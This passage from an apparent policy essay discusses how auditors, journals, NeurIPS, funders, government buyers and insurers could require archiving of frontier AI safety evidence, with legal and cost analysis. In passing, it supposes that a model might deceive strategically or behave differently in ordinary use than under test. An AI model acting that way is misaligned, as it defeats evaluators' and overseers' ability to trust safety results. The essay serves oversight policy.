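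The White House accord of 29 September gives outsiders a larger role. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

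None of the five dated commitments that Stan lists mentions what the auditors may see, who will read their findings or how long anyone must keep the evidence. A company could apparently meet its commitment by hiring someone to read its policies and interview its managers, although even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four audit levels involves testing the model.

The companies could still use their contracts to make these audits useful to an archive. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents in the Enron scandal, American regulators required accountants to keep their audit records for seven years. If AI auditors had a similar duty, someone other than the developer would hold copies of the logs they examined and the hashes of the models they tested.

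The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

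### Requiring a copy without requiring approval

A deposit rule need not delay a model's release by much. The developer could copy the weights in a few hours during final testing, then release the model as soon as an archive confirmed that it had the files. The usual objection to treating AI models like drugs, that approval would take too long, is therefore much stronger against a full review than against a deposit rule. The FDA normally takes about a year to review a new drug, and Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in service for only 14 months.

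In many countries, publishers already have to send the national library a copy of each new book, but the librarians do not decide whether the book is good enough to publish.

American constitutional law makes such a rule harder to impose on AI developers. In Valancourt Books v. Garland (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that the Copyright Office took a publisher's property without compensation when it demanded free copies of its books, because the publisher got no real benefit in return. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed the government to make pesticide companies submit secret test data, because they received permission to sell their products in exchange.

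A court might therefore reject a bare demand for weights worth billions of dollars, but accept deposit as a condition of a licence or a government contract. The archive would also have to keep any promise of secrecy, because the Supreme Court thought Monsanto might deserve compensation for the use of data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Requiring developers to retain the files themselves would be much safer legally, because they would keep their property.

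### What journals have managed to enforce

Journals have made researchers deposit material when doing so took little effort and editors could check it before publication. In 2005 the leading medical journals began refusing to consider trials that were not on a public register. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

Protein structures are an even better example. Journals normally require scientists who work out a protein's structure to deposit the positions of its atoms in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive now holds more than 200,000 structures.

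Rules about sharing drug-trial data have worked less well. Naudet and colleagues got usable data for fewer than half of the trials they studied, even from journals that required sharing, and the weaker rule that most leading journals adopted made no visible difference in surgery. By the time a reader asks for the data, the paper is already published, so the journal has lost most of its power over the authors.

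**AlphaFold 3.** Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the Protein Data Bank. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. The journal normally expects authors to share their code, but its editors made an exception. Readers got an outline of the program and a website that limited how many predictions they could make each day and which molecules they could study. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it.

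More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature*'s editors replied that companies do much of the world's research, and that journals should help them submit it to peer review. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. The licence excluded commercial use, and academics had to apply for the weights. By the time of the release, other groups had used the published description to build similar models.

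The editors had a reasonable argument, since the paper was useful without the code. But they could have delayed publication until DeepMind was ready to share the code. Instead, the scientists who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 had to press for it themselves, and competition from imitators may have helped. Pressure from users and competitors would be less effective for a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, because few scientists need the files for their own work, and no competitor can rebuild the test from a paragraph in a system card when both the test and the model are secret.

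### The proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to settle these terms before it accepts a paper. Authors would list every safety claim they make about a frontier model. For each claim they would state which checkpoint they tested, whether its safeguards were on and how uncertain the result was. They would then choose one of three levels of disclosure.

At the first level, the authors publish the prompts, code and marking rules, and can draw conclusions as usual. At the second, a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim. The third level is for evidence too dangerous to show even the panel. The authors can mention it as background but can't use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

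A paper could report that a model refused 94% of harmful prompts without following the rules, as long as it didn't use the figure to argue that the model was safe enough. But any paper that tested whether a frontier model could help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically would have to follow the rules whatever it concluded. Otherwise, authors could avoid them by leaving their conclusion unstated.

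NeurIPS would phase in the changes over three years. In the first year, it would add five questions to the form that authors already fill in, and ordinary reviewers would check the answers. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would test confidential review on at most five papers. Government AI institutes, independent evaluators and university laboratories would hold the material on secure systems. In the third, every accepted paper would carry a label showing how far outsiders had been able to check it. NeurIPS would reject papers whose authors claimed confidentiality in bad faith.

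Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper. That is enough time to judge whether a test was sensible, but not to re-mark a large one. Their invented example has 2,400 prompts, and reading each answer for two minutes would take 80 hours. The panel instead checks a sample marked by both people and the automated judge, and finds that the two disagree on about 8% of answers. At that rate, about 192 of the 2,400 marks could be wrong, which would matter a great deal if the score was close to the threshold. The analysis in the example had not allowed for these possible errors.

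The proposal answers some objections better than others. Some people say that dangerous material must stay secret, but Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the second and third levels don't require anyone to publish it. Others worry that a panel might leak secrets or favour a developer. The proposed safeguards are fixed terms, access logs and a rule that members withdraw if they have worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. A third objection is that a model may behave differently in ordinary use than in a test. Requiring authors to describe the test conditions would stop them from ignoring this problem, but wouldn't solve it.

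The two remaining objections are that developers don't need NeurIPS and that strict rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that companies want the prestige of peer review and that regulators give more weight to reviewed findings. This response is the least convincing part of their case. Their main example, Claude Mythos Preview, reached the public through Anthropic's reports, and New York accepts a system card as compliance with its law. A company can also publish a system card on the day it launches a model, without waiting months for a conference to decide.

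NeurIPS would have more influence over academics who rely on developers' claims. It could ask them to label any safety figure from a system card as unchecked, so that repeated citation didn't give the figure more authority. The proposal also sets no retention period for the confidential files the host holds. Without one, a doubt raised three years later might come too late to check.

### Funders and public computers

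Public funders can enforce grant conditions because most scientists will need another grant. Since January 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing it. NIH can consider a failure to follow the plan when it decides on future grants. Frontier developers raise money from investors and customers, so public funders can't put the same pressure on them. Investors could ask for an archive, but they would also lose money if it revealed something embarrassing.

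Funders could require any university team that tests a frontier model with public money to deposit its logs. This would give an archive records that no developer controlled, and it would not need a new law.

Operators of public supercomputers could set a similar condition, but frontier developers would rarely need to accept it. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100. Repeating Grok 4's training, which took 246 million chip-hours, would take the whole machine about five years. Groups that train models on public machines tend to be open already. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, for example, trained it on a public supercomputer and published nearly everything.

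Governments have also made little use of this opportunity. New York's final law exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to the state's researchers. The exemption makes sense because it avoids burdening universities, but the state could still make an archived record a condition of using the machines.

### Buyers and insurers

A buyer can get evidence that a seller would prefer to keep private by paying less when it is missing, as Germany's health system does. Since 2011, German law has required a company launching a new drug to submit its evidence, including full study reports, for comparison with existing treatments. If the evidence is incomplete, the authorities treat the drug's extra benefit as unproven, and health insurers usually pay no more for it than for the older treatment. The company can still sell the drug, but hiding a study becomes much less profitable.

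A government could buy AI on the same principle. It might disregard any safety claim without an archived log, or buy only models whose checkpoints the developer has agreed to keep. American agencies already require most cloud services to pass an outside security assessment, called FedRAMP, before using them, so technology companies are familiar with this kind of condition.

The amount the government spends on AI only partly shows how much influence it has over developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1. A company that charges $1 clearly wants the government as a customer, but it would lose little immediate revenue by turning down a deal whose conditions it disliked. Defence agencies may also prefer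 that outsiders know less about the models they use.

A government can adopt a purchasing rule more quickly than a general law, and the rule avoids much of the constitutional problem because the developer gets a contract in return. Its main limitation is that a company could keep careful records for the version it sells to the government and none for a riskier model that only its own staff use.

Insurers that cover AI risks have a reason to support an archive, because they lose money when a safety claim is wrong. They could require a developer to keep its logs, just as they might require a factory to keep maintenance records. But in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, and an insurer can't demand evidence about a risk it refuses to cover.

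Governments could change this by making insurance compulsory. The owner of a large American nuclear power plant has to buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If frontier developers had a similar duty, insurers would have the power and a motive to examine the developers' tests. Insurers would probably keep their findings private, because an insurer that had to pay victims after an accident would share the developer's interest in showing that the model was not to blame. Anyone else would still need a deposit rule to see the evidence.

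### Who would pay

Whoever requires the archive also affects who pays for it.

| Who makes the demand | What they can withhold | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with a filing rule | Permission to operate | Developers, through a compulsory fee |
| The European Commission | Access to the EU market | Developers for storage, taxpayers for inspections |
| NeurIPS | Publication, or a strong conclusion | The institutions hosting the review, or the NeurIPS Foundation |
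| A public funder | Future grants | Taxpayers |
| A government buyer | A contract | Taxpayers, through a higher price |
| An insurer | Cover | Developers, through their premiums |

Storage would be a negligible expense for developers. Security, staff and checks would cost far more. Writing new questions for a single re-test like the virus biologist's would cost more than twice as much as storing three copies of a model for 25 years.

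New York already requires large developers to share the cost of the new state office, and the same method could fund an archive. If a national archive cost $20 million a year and ten developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest ones. By comparison, the FDA charged drug companies about $4.7 million in its 2026 financial year to review a single application that included clinical data.

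Critics of the FDA's fees worry that an agency may go easy on the companies that fund it. A compulsory fee is still safer than the arrangement at YODA, which depends on a research grant from Johnson & Johnson, because a company can't withhold a compulsory fee when it dislikes a result. It is also safer than letting each developer hire its own auditor, as the White House accord does, because an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

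The fee should cover re-analysis as well as storage. Drug companies and charities paid for the platforms that hold trial data, but hardly anyone paid researchers to check old results, and few researchers did so.
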